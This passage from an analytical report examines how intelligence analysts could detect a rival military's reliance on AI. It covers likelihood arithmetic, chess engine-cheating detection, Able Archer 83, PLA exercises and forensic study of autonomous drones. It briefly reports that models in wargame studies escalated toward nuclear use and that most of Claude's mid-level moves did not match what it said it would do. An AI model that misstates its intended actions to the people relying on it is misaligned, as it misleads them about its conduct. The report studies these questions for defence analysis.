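0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.255 − 0.168 = 0.087

To move from 50 to about 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, which is ln 20, or about 3.0 units. At an average of 0.087 units per decision, that takes about 34 decisions. But in roughly one case in nine, a model would happen to escalate so rarely in 34 decisions that the evidence would point to a human.

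In a real crisis, an outsider may see five or six decisions of comparable weight. Three escalations in five would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favour of the model, raising the estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. Even five escalations in five would give a ratio of only 13 to 1, so five decisions cannot produce a ratio of 20 to 1 in the model's favour.

Human editing makes the task much harder. If officers follow the model in half the decisions and their own judgement in the rest, the force escalates 40 per cent of the time. The same formula then gives 0.023 units per decision, and the analyst needs about 133 decisions. The decisions in one crisis are also not independent, because the same few people, or the same software with the same instructions, make all of them in response to the same events.

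The most generous assumption is that the analyst knows both escalation rates. Suppose instead that the analyst thought the rival's model was equally likely to be a hawkish one that escalates in 50 per cent of decisions or a cautious one that escalates in 10 per cent. The average would be 30 per cent, the same as for humans, so the first decision would give no evidence of whether the model or a human had made it, whether or not the rival escalated.

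Routine encounters, such as interceptions of patrol aircraft, could supply 34 decisions within months. But a force may use different officers and software for those encounters than it would in a war scare. Even the same decision-maker may behave differently in a crisis. In Payne's games, Claude's low-level moves usually matched what it had said it would do, but most of its mid-level moves did not.

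### Why the same method works in chess

In chess, investigators detect computer use from the moves a player chooses. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than people, and some players secretly consult them. According to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

To detect cheating in chess, an investigator runs a reference engine on every position in a game and compares its top moves with the player's. In the standard test, which the international chess federation uses, the investigator checks whether the player chose the engine's top move more often than someone of that strength should. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that also uses the order of the moves. Honest players make more mistakes when positions get harder, whereas someone who consults an engine at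 those moments plays better. In simulated games, the test detected 98 per cent of blatant cheats but hardly any of those who took only subtle help.

The arithmetic of the previous example shows why. Suppose an honest player chooses the engine's top move 50 per cent of the time, and a cheat who copies nearly everything chooses it 95 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). Each move then yields about 0.49 units, and the investigator reaches 20 to 1 after about six moves. If the cheat takes help on only one move in ten, the rate of matching moves rises from 50 to just 54.5 per cent, and the investigator needs about 740 moves, or more than 18 games of 40 moves each. Cheats know this and limit how often they take help. An officer who accepts AI advice on a few important decisions would be just as hard to detect, even without meaning to hide anything.

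The chess investigator also has the exact position, a suitable engine and many honest games for comparison. A crisis analyst can't see the intelligence reports the rival's leaders had, and there is no record of thousands of similar crises that humans handled alone. The analyst might guess from the PLA's contracts that it uses a DeepSeek model, but even a correct guess would not provide a dependable reference. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to DeepSeek-V3.2 five times, all five answers agreed on only 25 per cent of the questions. On 42 per cent, some answers were nuclear and others were not. Their setting let answers vary. A military could choose a steadier one, but an outsider would not know whether it had.

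### The decision nobody saw

The analyst's count misses some of the most important decisions. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a year when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. These were false alarms, triggered when Oko's satellites picked up sunlight on high-altitude clouds.

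Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, judged the warning false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about it that night. No missiles arrived, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate. The public first heard about the incident in 1998 from Petrov's former commander.

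An officer had overruled a machine's warning of attack, but American observers had nothing to record. They would have seen the same quiet night if the satellites had raised no alarm, or if a program had automatically rejected any alarm that radar did not confirm. Outside observers may therefore be unable to distinguish an officer's independent judgment from a purely automatic system.

When outsiders miss acts of restraint, they overestimate how often human leaders escalate. If they notice every escalation but only half of all acts of restraint, leaders who escalate in 30 of 100 decisions would leave a visible record of 30 escalations and 35 acts of restraint, a rate of 46 per cent. A researcher who runs a model in a simulation sees every restrained choice. If the model escalated in 50 per cent of its decisions, the leaders would appear to behave almost exactly like it, although their true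 rate is 30 per cent.

### Patterns that would tell an analyst more

How often a rival escalates is therefore poor evidence of how far it defers to AI. A few less common patterns of reaction would be better evidence, because careful human judgement does not easily produce them.

| Pattern | Why it could point to deference | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Distant units respond identically to an unfamiliar event | They follow the same software | Shared orders, training or headquarters |
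| Several units make the same strange mistake | Nobody checked the software's advice | They all used the same faulty data |
| Behaviour changes abruptly after a software update | The software was driving the decisions | A new commander, new orders or retraining |
| Official messages take on a model's wording | Staff pass on what the software writes | Staff use it for drafting but decide themselves |

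Identical responses to a familiar event are weak evidence of deference to AI, because armies drill their units to react in the same way. Soviet radar units went on alert whenever American bombers flew straight at the border, with no AI advising them. Identical responses to an event that no standing order covers are stronger evidence. If three distant units under different commanders all answered such an event with the same unusual manoeuvre, an analyst might judge that this had a 20 per cent chance of happening with high deference and a 4 per cent chance without it. These invented figures give a ratio of 5, which would raise an estimate of the probability of high deference from 50 to 83 per cent. They assume that no headquarters coordinated the response, which intercepted communications might help to establish. Differing responses would be much weaker evidence against deference, since one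 model can give different units different answers to the same question.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of deference to AI than shared successes, because several competent officers may each find the best response but are unlikely to independently choose the same bad one. The main weakness of this test is that shared data can also cause shared mistakes. In the strike on the school at Minab, for example, any unit that relied on the outdated American target database could have chosen the same building, whether or not software had recommended it.

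Official messages avoid the sample-size problem, since even a short statement contains hundreds of words. Solopova and colleagues found that particular models used distinctive vocabulary when explaining their choices. A defence ministry's statements might similarly show that someone had drafted them with a certain model. But a press officer can ask a chatbot to polish the announcement of a decision that a general made alone, so the wording would not show that anyone had deferred to AI.

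Software updates come closest to an experiment, provided the analyst can learn their dates, perhaps from a maintenance contract or a defector. Comparing behaviour before and after an update would still require many incidents. If a force escalated in 6 of 20 incidents before an update and 10 of 20 after it, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in six. The evidence would be stronger if the military updated one region at a time and behaviour changed in each region just after its own update. A new national policy would be unlikely to follow that schedule, but retraining might if instructors travelled with the new software.

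Even a change that clearly followed the updates would show only that the software influences decisions. North's careful officer would also approve different targets if the software proposed different ones. To tell North from South, the analyst needs an update that makes the advice worse. North's officer would reject more proposals, so North's force would behave much as before, while South's officer would approve the bad advice and South's force would make new mistakes.

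Some of these patterns are also easier to fake or hide than others. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, so a government might want to look more automated than it is. It could easily order distant units to react identically, but it is unlikely to act on bad advice in a crisis just for show, because it would lose ships or aircraft. Hiding deference is easier, since a staff that follows its software closely can vary the timing and details of its orders while keeping the substance. That would disguise identical responses from distant units, but it would not prevent the mistakes that follow from bad advice.

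## What exercises show

A crisis gives an outsider perhaps five or six decisions to study, while a large exercise can produce hundreds. Armies tend to hold their big exercises at about the same time each year, so a rival can have satellites and listening posts ready and compare one year with the next. But the participants know they are not at war, and many know what will happen next.

Even an analyst who can't read the messages can record when orders leave a headquarters, when units act on them, and how many messages pass between which headquarters. Photographs and visitors' accounts may show how many staff work in the command post. The analyst can also note what changes when a communications link fails or the umpires alter the scenario. Timing can be easier to interpret in an exercise than in war, because the umpires may announce each event to the participants, and an eavesdropper can measure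 the response time from that announcement.

Scripted events are poor evidence of deference. An officer who approves a proposal after ten seconds may have read the exercise plan the night before, so North's careful officer could be as quick as South's. A surprise is better for distinguishing a careful headquarters from a deferential one, especially if it makes the software wrong. If the umpires add a hospital to the system's target list without warning, a careful headquarters might order the strike 20 per cent of the time and a deferential one 85 per cent (both figures are invented). An order to strike would raise the estimated probability of high deference from 50 to 81 per cent, and a refusal would lower it to 16. If everyone had known about the hospital beforehand, both headquarters would have refused, and the analyst could not have told them apart.

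### Three minutes from order to launch

Exercises can make a force look faster than it would be in war. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reported that about 95 per cent of Soviet silo-based missiles were ready to launch at several minutes' notice in the early 1980s. In exercises, crews launched some missiles within three minutes of receiving the order. But those crews expected the order, and they could have been much slower in a surprise attack.

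The three minutes began only when the order reached the crews, though such a short time, with little room for doubt, might lead an outsider to suspect automation. Before that, the leadership had to confer, agree and instruct the General Staff, probably within ten minutes of confirming an attack. The Soviet Union had automated the transmission of orders, but a few elderly men still decided whether to launch. According to the Board, probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch, and only the top leadership could release the codes that unlocked the missiles.

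Response times in an exercise show how fast a force can act in good conditions, rather than how fast it would act in war. People who expect an order don't stop to wonder whether it is genuine or to ask for confirmation, which is when somebody might refuse. Their speed can therefore make a force look more deferential than it would be in war. But years of rehearsal may teach crews to obey without asking, which could shrink the difference.

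Some fast response times are also hard to sustain. In 1981 the Soviet navy ordered submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. Lower-level officers thought this was unrealistic because it would strain maintenance and they could not keep it up indefinitely. Similarly, a staff that handles 300 AI proposals an hour during a two-day exercise may have had its best officers on duty and unusually clean data, and may not be able to keep up that pace in normal operations.

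### Able Archer 83

An analyst can also see too little in an exercise. In November 1983, during an annual exercise called Able Archer, NATO headquarters practised requesting and passing on permission to use nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence watched the exercise, and American intelligence watched the Soviet reaction.

Able Archer involved staffs rather than troops, but the 1983 version had several unusual features. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, quotes a British report from March 1984 that lists some of them. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, but this time they were brought to it in stages from normal readiness, through messages, as would happen before a real war. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013)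 adds that participants several times called B-52 flights "strikes" by mistake, and that the exercise followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. The Board was also told that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. However, according to NATO's own summary, the exercise had less nuclear play than in previous years.

Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, describes what the Americans recorded of the Soviet response when he was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. By the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to staff their command posts around the clock, and to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' notice. One squadron then had an unexpected weight and balance problem and asked to leave off its jamming pods. Perroots's analysts concluded that it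 was loading a set of weapons for war that it had never loaded before. This request is better evidence than the alert order, because a unit that was only making a show of preparing would not have had this problem.

The Soviets also stopped all flights except intelligence missions, but the Americans missed this for about a week because each day without flights had an innocent explanation. The alert began on a Wednesday night, so the first two days without flights led into a weekend, and the following Monday was the holiday for the Russian Revolution. No one raised a warning until around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert.

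A calculation with invented numbers shows what the analysts could have concluded by that first weekend. Suppose the force never flies at weekends or on holidays, so that only Thursday and Friday provide evidence, and that weather or maintenance grounds it on one weekday in five. Both days would pass without flying in 4 per cent of ordinary weeks if the groundings were independent, or in up to 20 per cent if one spell of bad weather could ground the force on both. A secret halt would make the quiet 5 to 25 times as likely as in an ordinary week. If analysts expected such a halt in one week out of 200, they should have raised its probability to between 2 and 11 per cent, which is high enough to justify photographing an airfield but too low to put anyone on alert.

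In May 1984, a US intelligence estimate dismissed the Soviet reaction as a counter-exercise, "somewhat greater than usual". The estimate argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had feared an attack. The argument has some force, but the Board found that analysts had assumed that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness. The estimate also gave a separate, sufficient explanation for each Soviet action, and so gave little weight to the overall pattern.

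Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The Board had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried them but found it hard to gauge how much. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA study of the wider war scare, also leans towards genuine fear. That scare included a KGB computer model called VRYAN. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) relies on Eastern bloc records and interviews and finds that the two sides did not come close to war. East German intelligence knew the script in advance. A Soviet general recalled that his side monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed it would recognise a real order.

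Several Soviet officers told interviewers that Able Archer had been nothing special. Jones points out that Soviet analysts knew the exercise as part of a larger series called Autumn Forge, so these denials are weaker evidence than they seem. Marshal Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but he named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous NATO exercises.

The evidence for the alert is strong, but the evidence that Soviet commanders expected an attack that week is weak, so Miles may be right about the danger. The 1984 estimate was still overconfident, since it acknowledged inadequate information about Soviet leaders' thinking. Analysts looking for AI in a rival's command could easily repeat its mistakes. A smaller staff, a faster order and a missing approval message each have an ordinary explanation, and a lack of information about a headquarters is not evidence that its officers check the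 software's advice.

### Exercises with AI in 2026

In October 2026, PLA Daily described a drill by a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. 张, 李 and 毛 (2026), in *用好AI为战斗力赋能* ("Use AI well to add combat power"), report that a higher headquarters warned of an unidentified aircraft. The commander on the spot judged the threat high and put the unit on its highest level of combat duty. An order to jam the aircraft followed, but the umpires announced that the jamming had failed. The aircraft came within a kilometre while a weapon's sight locked on and the system corrected the aim for wind and humidity. The account ends before anyone fires, so a reader can't tell who would have given the order to fire or how long they would have had to consider it.

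In this exercise AI played the enemy and analysed the training data, so the story isn't evidence of where the brigade falls on the delegation scale. The scoring could still affect deference later. The system shows which team reacted slowly, and a team that loses marks for slowness has a reason to check less. If the brigade later received software that proposed targets, its crews might keep that habit. The failed jamming looks like an unscripted event, but the reporters don't say whether the crew knew about it beforehand.

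The PLA also tested an AI decision-support system abroad, in Laos. *AI-powered medical train debuts at China-Laos joint humanitarian rescue exercise* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for receiving casualties that uses large AI models throughout treatment. A joint command centre ordered the medical units to the disaster site, so the software on the train did not make that decision. An observer would learn more about deference from a case in which the system and a doctor disagreed about a patient. Lao medical staff took part and may have seen such a disagreement, which could make them better witnesses than a press photographer. Even then, officers may treat AI advice about targets differently from how doctors treat AI advice about patients.

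Other accounts are less informative. 解放军报's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) ("Use AI thinking to promote realistic training") reports that an "intelligent system" was used during a live force-on-force exercise at a Chinese army base, but not whether the system advised anyone. Chinese troops also joined Russia's Center-2026 exercise, where command and control was one of the subjects. Li (2026), in *Chinese PLA completes Russia’s Center-2026 exercise with 99A tanks, unmanned systems*, cites a television report that drone "swarms" gave ground troops precise information about targets. That would be level 1 at most, unless the software also proposed which target to hit.

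*The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reports that US Army and industry speakers think AI might move intelligence faster between levels of command. Outsiders could test this by timing reports in an exercise, but faster reports would not show how closely a commander reads them.

### What to compare

A single exercise is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Three comparisons are worth planning for.

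| Comparison | Possible sign of heavy reliance on AI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| With and without communications links | Orders slow down or get worse when staff lose remote software, or continue unchanged when the software is local | Staff miss the data rather than the advice, or commanders have authority to act alone |
| Before and after a cut in staff | The same number of orders leave in the same time | The posts were clerical, or the staff had time to spare |
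| Scripted phase and free play | Orders are just as fast after a surprise, and several units make the same mistake | The units are well drilled, or they share faulty data |

The same result in a test with links cut can mean opposite things depending on where the software runs, so the analyst has to find that out first. If it runs in a distant data centre, cutting the link removes the AI, and a staff that relied on it should struggle. If it runs on computers in the command post, the staff keeps the AI but loses contact with its superiors. Units that carry on at full speed may then be following the software, or their officers may hold predelegated authority and be using their own judgement.

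Unchanged output after a staff cut is evidence of deference only if the remaining officers have too little time to review each proposal. By the capacity formula, ten officers who handle 300 proposals in a 12-hour shift have 24 minutes for each. Five would have 12 minutes, which is still North's pace, so unchanged output would not show that they were deferring to the AI. One officer would have 2.4 minutes. The US Army's exercises with Maven involved a far deeper cut, but without published review times they don't show whether officers deferred to the system.

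The analyst should also watch a headquarters without the software, because staffs improve with practice. Suppose a headquarters with AI cuts its average time per order from 30 minutes to 12 between two annual exercises, while a similar one without AI goes from 30 to 24. Practice or an easier scenario probably explains six of the 18 minutes saved. The software may have saved the other 12, either by collecting data faster or by shortening the officers' review. Free play can help show which, because a staff that has stopped reviewing should miss more of the errors it wasn't warned about.

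### Exercises staged for an audience

Armies also hold exercises to be seen. According to Jones, the American general in charge of the 1983 airlift in Europe described its aims as "both political and military" and said that Eastern bloc countries watched closely. To look careful, a government can put an officer at every screen to give approval on the day foreign observers visit, or it can rehearse the same scenario all week to look fast. Units may also want to impress their own superiors, as in the false reporting that Lim described in the PLA.

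What a force does in an exercise is more likely to be genuine if it is hard to sustain. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, advised President Reagan to separate political bluster from actions that "also carry large costs", such as keeping conscripts beyond their normal term. Giving every proposal a 12-minute review throughout a large exercise would slow a force considerably, so it is more convincing than an officer nodding at a screen for visitors, which takes almost no effort.

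Analysts can also learn from what a force tries to hide. The Board took the Soviet alert more seriously because commanders had ordered many of the steps in secret. A rival could deliberately leak a false secret. American analysts considered whether Moscow had done this with its intelligence directives, but in 1985 they strongly doubted it. An analyst could check a demonstration of human control against the same headquarters' message traffic from the week before. If orders took 12 minutes with visitors in the room and one minute without them, the shorter time would better indicate how the staff normally works.

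## Captured weapons and radio emissions

When a drone crashes without exploding, the other side can take it apart. Its computer may still hold the software that was steering it, and nobody staged this evidence for foreign observers. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, flying in a group of about six, headed for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), they concluded that an operator had sent the drone to that petrol station and that the drone itself then chose what to hit there, most likely a propane tank. If they are right, the drone was operating at level 5 on the delegation scale, but only for the very narrow decision of what to hit at the station.

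### Taking a drone apart

Examiners can start with a weapon's onboard computer. The Zaporizhzhia drones carried a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software in flight. The module makes autonomous targeting possible, but a drone can also use it just to navigate, or to stay on a target that a pilot has picked. The number of such parts is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* lists 705 "AI-relevant" components from Russian unmanned systems, but the total includes memory units and sensors.

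Finding no advanced computer in a captured weapon can be more informative than finding one. Ukrainian specialists found none on board the Orion, a large Russian drone, so it probably wasn't picking out targets from video by itself. But its maker, Kronshtadt, had advertised AI in the operator's workstation, which is on the ground and wouldn't be in the drone's wreckage. A weapon can also select a target without any modern AI. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, which homes in on radar emissions.

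The sensors and stored files show what the computer was for. Terrain images let a drone compare the ground below with a map and stay on course when satellite navigation fails, so they are evidence of autonomous navigation only. A model trained to recognise propane tanks is evidence about targeting. Examiners also need to know what the software does after it recognises a propane tank, because it might draw a box on a pilot's screen, wait for approval or start a dive. They could find out by running the recovered software on a test bench, feeding it video and recording the steering commands it produces.

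The Russians had not encrypted the module from the Zaporizhzhia attack. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they could see its terrain images and read code showing which targets the drone had been trained to attack. If the module had been encrypted, they would have known only that the drone had a processor and a camera but no antenna, which would also fit a drone that matches terrain on its way to a fixed point. A rival can therefore easily hide the most important evidence by encrypting it.

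Examiners next check for a control link by looking for an antenna, a mobile-phone modem or a spool of optical fibre. A link shows only that somebody could have flown the drone.

A log of the last flight can settle that question if its timestamps show whether the drone detected the target before or after it last received a command. The Lancet, a Russian attack drone, could be guided to its target by a human pilot or by AI, and its parts would be identical afterwards. One operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". When the manufacturer credited Lancets with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists watched the footage and told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

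Intact wrecks are also an unrepresentative sample, because an autonomous drone that works destroys itself. Suppose a force launches 100 piloted drones and 100 autonomous ones. If jamming brings down 30 of the piloted drones intact and 10 of the autonomous ones fail to explode, autonomous drones make up half of the attacks but only a quarter of the intact wrecks.

### The jamming test

A defender can learn something about how a drone is controlled while it is still in flight. A pilot who steers by radio needs a video feed, so the drone has to transmit. If the defender jams the link and the drone keeps pursuing its target, the drone may be acting autonomously, but there are several other explanations.

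The invented figures below describe 100 drones that attack a defended position. The jammer blocks radio control but not satellite navigation.

| Type of drone | Number | Still attack when jammed | What examiners would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | 50 | 2, because the jamming fails | Antenna |
| Piloted by radio, then locks on to the pilot's target | 20 | 10, already locked on | Antenna, camera and processor |
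| Piloted through optical fibre | 15 | 15 | Spool of fibre |
| Flies to preset coordinates | 10 | 10 | Stored coordinates, no target-recognition software |
| Chooses its own target | 5 | 5 | Target-recognition software that can start an attack |

Of the 42 drones that keep coming, only five, or about 12 per cent, choose their own targets. If examiners find neither an antenna nor fibre in a wreck, only the last two types remain, and the probability that the drone chose its own target rises to a third. Examiners would have to use the stored software to tell these two types apart. A moving target would also help, since a drone with preset coordinates can't follow a lorry that drives away after launch.

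A drone in Ukraine that emits no radio signal and is unaffected by jamming may well be using a fibre-optic cable instead of AI, with a person watching its camera feed throughout the flight. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) reports that Russia has fibre-optic drones with a range of 50 km.

The test can also miss autonomy. A Ukrainian battalion commander analysed a small Russian drone that jamming had brought down in the Kherson region. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, the drone carried an automatic guidance system for the last stage of an attack, but the system had not yet locked on to a target. An observer with only the radio evidence would have classed it as an ordinary piloted drone.

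None of the six or so drones in Zaporizhzhia was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article. It is therefore very unlikely that pilots were steering them by radio, provided the listeners covered the right frequencies. The code is better evidence against guidance by optical fibre or preset coordinates. But Ukrainian officials are the source for what the code does, and Meduza notes that the article does not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. An outsider can therefore be sure about the hardware in those two, but has to rely on Ukraine for the software.

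### The V2U

Before the Molniya, Ukraine had already described another Russian drone, the V2U, as choosing its own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published an examination of the V2U, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia had first used in combat that February. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a Jetson Orin, a high-quality camera, a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold terrain images and a downward-facing laser sensor. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the directorate's statement that the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets".

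The same examination found a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company, through which a pilot could fly the V2U manually. CSIS cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that lacked the communication parts an operator would need. Both findings could be correct, because the Russians appear to have changed the design over time. If so, one batch may be autonomous while the autonomy of another remains unproven. For the drones with SIM cards, Ukraine could have checked the phone company's records, a kind of evidence few defenders ever get. Those records might show whether a drone was uploading video in its last minutes.

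In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who works with the military, reported that seven Russian V2U drones had attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Before diving they formed a circle, apparently using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. If the drones selected those targets, Russia had delegated much more to them than to a drone that picks a tank at a petrol station chosen by an operator. But Beskrestnov inferred from the drones' behaviour that they had chosen the targets, and a pilot controlling them over the phone network could also have chosen the market.

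Long War Journal suggests two reasons an autonomous V2U would attack apparently civilian targets. The drone's software may have mistaken them for military ones, or its programmers may have counted civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops use them. In the second case, the drone would have been carrying out a human policy. Its stored list of target types could help distinguish a policy from a mistake.

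CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and the evidence supports that wording. But nearly all of the evidence comes from Ukraine, so several articles about the V2U do not count as separate examinations of it. By March 2026, Ukraine's public database of Russian weapons listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 weapons, with links to the networks that procured them (DroneXL, 2026). The database is useful for tracing suppliers, but one complete flight log would be more useful for judging autonomy.

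### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 many people took a drone's advertised capability as proof that it had attacked people on its own. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

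That sentence has no footnote. Its "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The important fact for an embargo was that the drone had reached Libya, and the panel listed it as a Turkish transfer identified on 27 May 2020.

News coverage went further, with Bode and Watts citing a CNET headline that an autonomous drone had "attacked soldiers in Libya all on its own". The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) read the passage more carefully, as reporting possible use without confirming that unsupervised drones had killed anyone. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, judged it "impossible to say" whether the attack had crossed the threshold to autonomous weapons. People on the ground could not have known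 whether the drones had a link to an operator, since autonomous and piloted drones look the same.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that its drone had attacked autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports. Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, also denied it but conceded that Turkey could field the capability, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both had obvious reasons to deny it. The Kargu-2 also has a radio control link, so an operator could have flown it manually. The public record therefore establishes that the drone was in Libya and that an autonomous mode was technically feasible, but not that anyone used that mode there. A flight log, the operator's control station or a radio recording from the day could have shown whether anyone did.

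A lack of public reports can also mislead. Around the start of 2026, a New York Times article held in the AI Incident Database reported that no publicly known drone in the war in Ukraine automated every step of a mission. In June a Ukrainian manufacturer said that its drones had done so two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the manufacturer's account that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer directly claims use, which the UN panel did not, but it also sells drones.

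### Why a drone reveals little about a headquarters

A captured drone can show what a force delegated to a weapon. It can't show how far a headquarters defers to AI.

Militaries have different reasons for making drones autonomous than for deferring to AI in planning. Russia has made drones more independent because jamming cuts their links and because their pilots have become prime targets. Neither problem gives a general a reason to accept a plan that software proposes. A force could launch self-targeting drones while its staff officers reject a third of the AI's proposals, as in North, or fly only piloted drones while its officers approve nearly everything, as in South.

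Even the target coordinates stored in a drone are little help in judging how far its operators deferred to AI. A petrol station's coordinates are the same whether a colonel chose it from a map or approved it in 20 seconds from an AI-generated list. The U.S. Army judged in December 2025 that Russia had mainly used AI on the battlefield to analyse data, and such work leaves little trace in a wrecked drone.

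### What a seized terminal could add

A captured ground terminal would be more useful, depending on its type. Bode and Watts describe how the control station for an attack drone displays the drone's position and camera feed, and lets an operator plan a route, take manual control and inspect a target before the strike. Its records could show whether a person selected the target, which would have resolved the Kargu-2 case. A tablet running Groza, the Russian artillery software, would hold firing calculations. Only a terminal for a decision-support system would record what the AI recommended to staff officers and how they responded.

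Suppose a force overruns a command post and recovers a log of 300 target proposals, of which officers approved 294 after a median of 20 seconds. That 98 per cent approval rate is as ambiguous as South's. But unlike the officers, the captors know which of the targets were their own decoys.

The most useful decoys are those that a second look would have exposed, such as a dummy missile launcher that appears cold in an infrared image available on the same terminal. If a careful officer would approve such a decoy 30 per cent of the time and a deferential officer 90 per cent (both figures are invented), one approval raises the estimated probability of deference from 50 to 75 per cent. Five in a row would raise it above 99 per cent if the approvals were independent. The probability would be lower if the decoys shared a design or one tired officer approved them all, because the approvals would then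 not be fully independent.

The log would still show only when officers clicked, not how carefully they had considered a proposal. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds may have spent ten minutes discussing it with a colleague beforehand, and one who left a proposal open for ten minutes may have been away from the desk. Messages between staff and interviews with those captured could help distinguish these cases. A command post close enough to the front to be overrun may also work more hastily than a theatre headquarters, so its habits may not be typical of the army.

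Militaries can make this evidence hard to get. They can encrypt terminals, erase them remotely or keep the logs on a distant server so that a captured machine holds few records. A rival could also leave a doctored terminal behind to make its officers look careful. This would be hard to do well, because the captors could compare the approved targets and times in the logs with the strikes that took place. Invented review times would be harder to catch, and review times matter most for judging deference.

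## How accurate past judgements of foreign automation have been

In peacetime, intelligence services have no captured command posts to search, so they rely on human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images and whatever the rival publishes. A recruited officer or a defector can describe how staff treat the software's proposals, though each has usually seen only a small part of the organisation. Intercepts show when orders leave a headquarters and sometimes what officers think of the orders. Images show antennas, data centres and command posts, but not how carefully the officers inside study a proposal. Journals, tenders and television footage show what a military wants and what it is willing to display.

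People and intercepts are the best sources on deference. Services also guard them most closely, so little of what they provide reaches the public.

### What American agencies say in public

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted a section of its March Annual Threat Assessment to AI. It wrote that AI had been used in recent conflicts to "influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking", but did not name the armed forces involved. The United States had begun bombing Iran two weeks before the assessment's cut-off date, so the sentence may describe American practice as much as any rival's. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and list its talent, data, funding and foreign partnerships, which are reasons to think that China can build good software. They do not estimate how often Chinese officers follow the software's recommendations.

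In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, a written statement to Congress, Defense Intelligence Agency director Adams reported that the PLA's need for real-time data to support operations and decision-making "continues to fuel demand" for Chinese-made command and intelligence systems. Russia is modernising its early warning and nuclear command networks, and since 2023 it has used drones with limited AI for navigation and target detection. The statement does not address how far any rival's commanders defer to software.

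Adams is more specific about delegation to people. Before the 2026 war, Iran named successors for its military commanders and decentralised command, which partly offset the strikes on its leaders. Outsiders can judge how well that kind of arrangement works in a war by whether units keep fighting after their commanders die, but they can see much less of how well reliance on AI works.

The public silence is weak evidence that the agencies have no estimate. Adams told Congress that more detail was available at higher classifications. If the agencies would publish a firm estimate only 10 per cent of the time, a reader who thought it 50 per cent likely that they had one should lower that to about 47 per cent after seeing none published.

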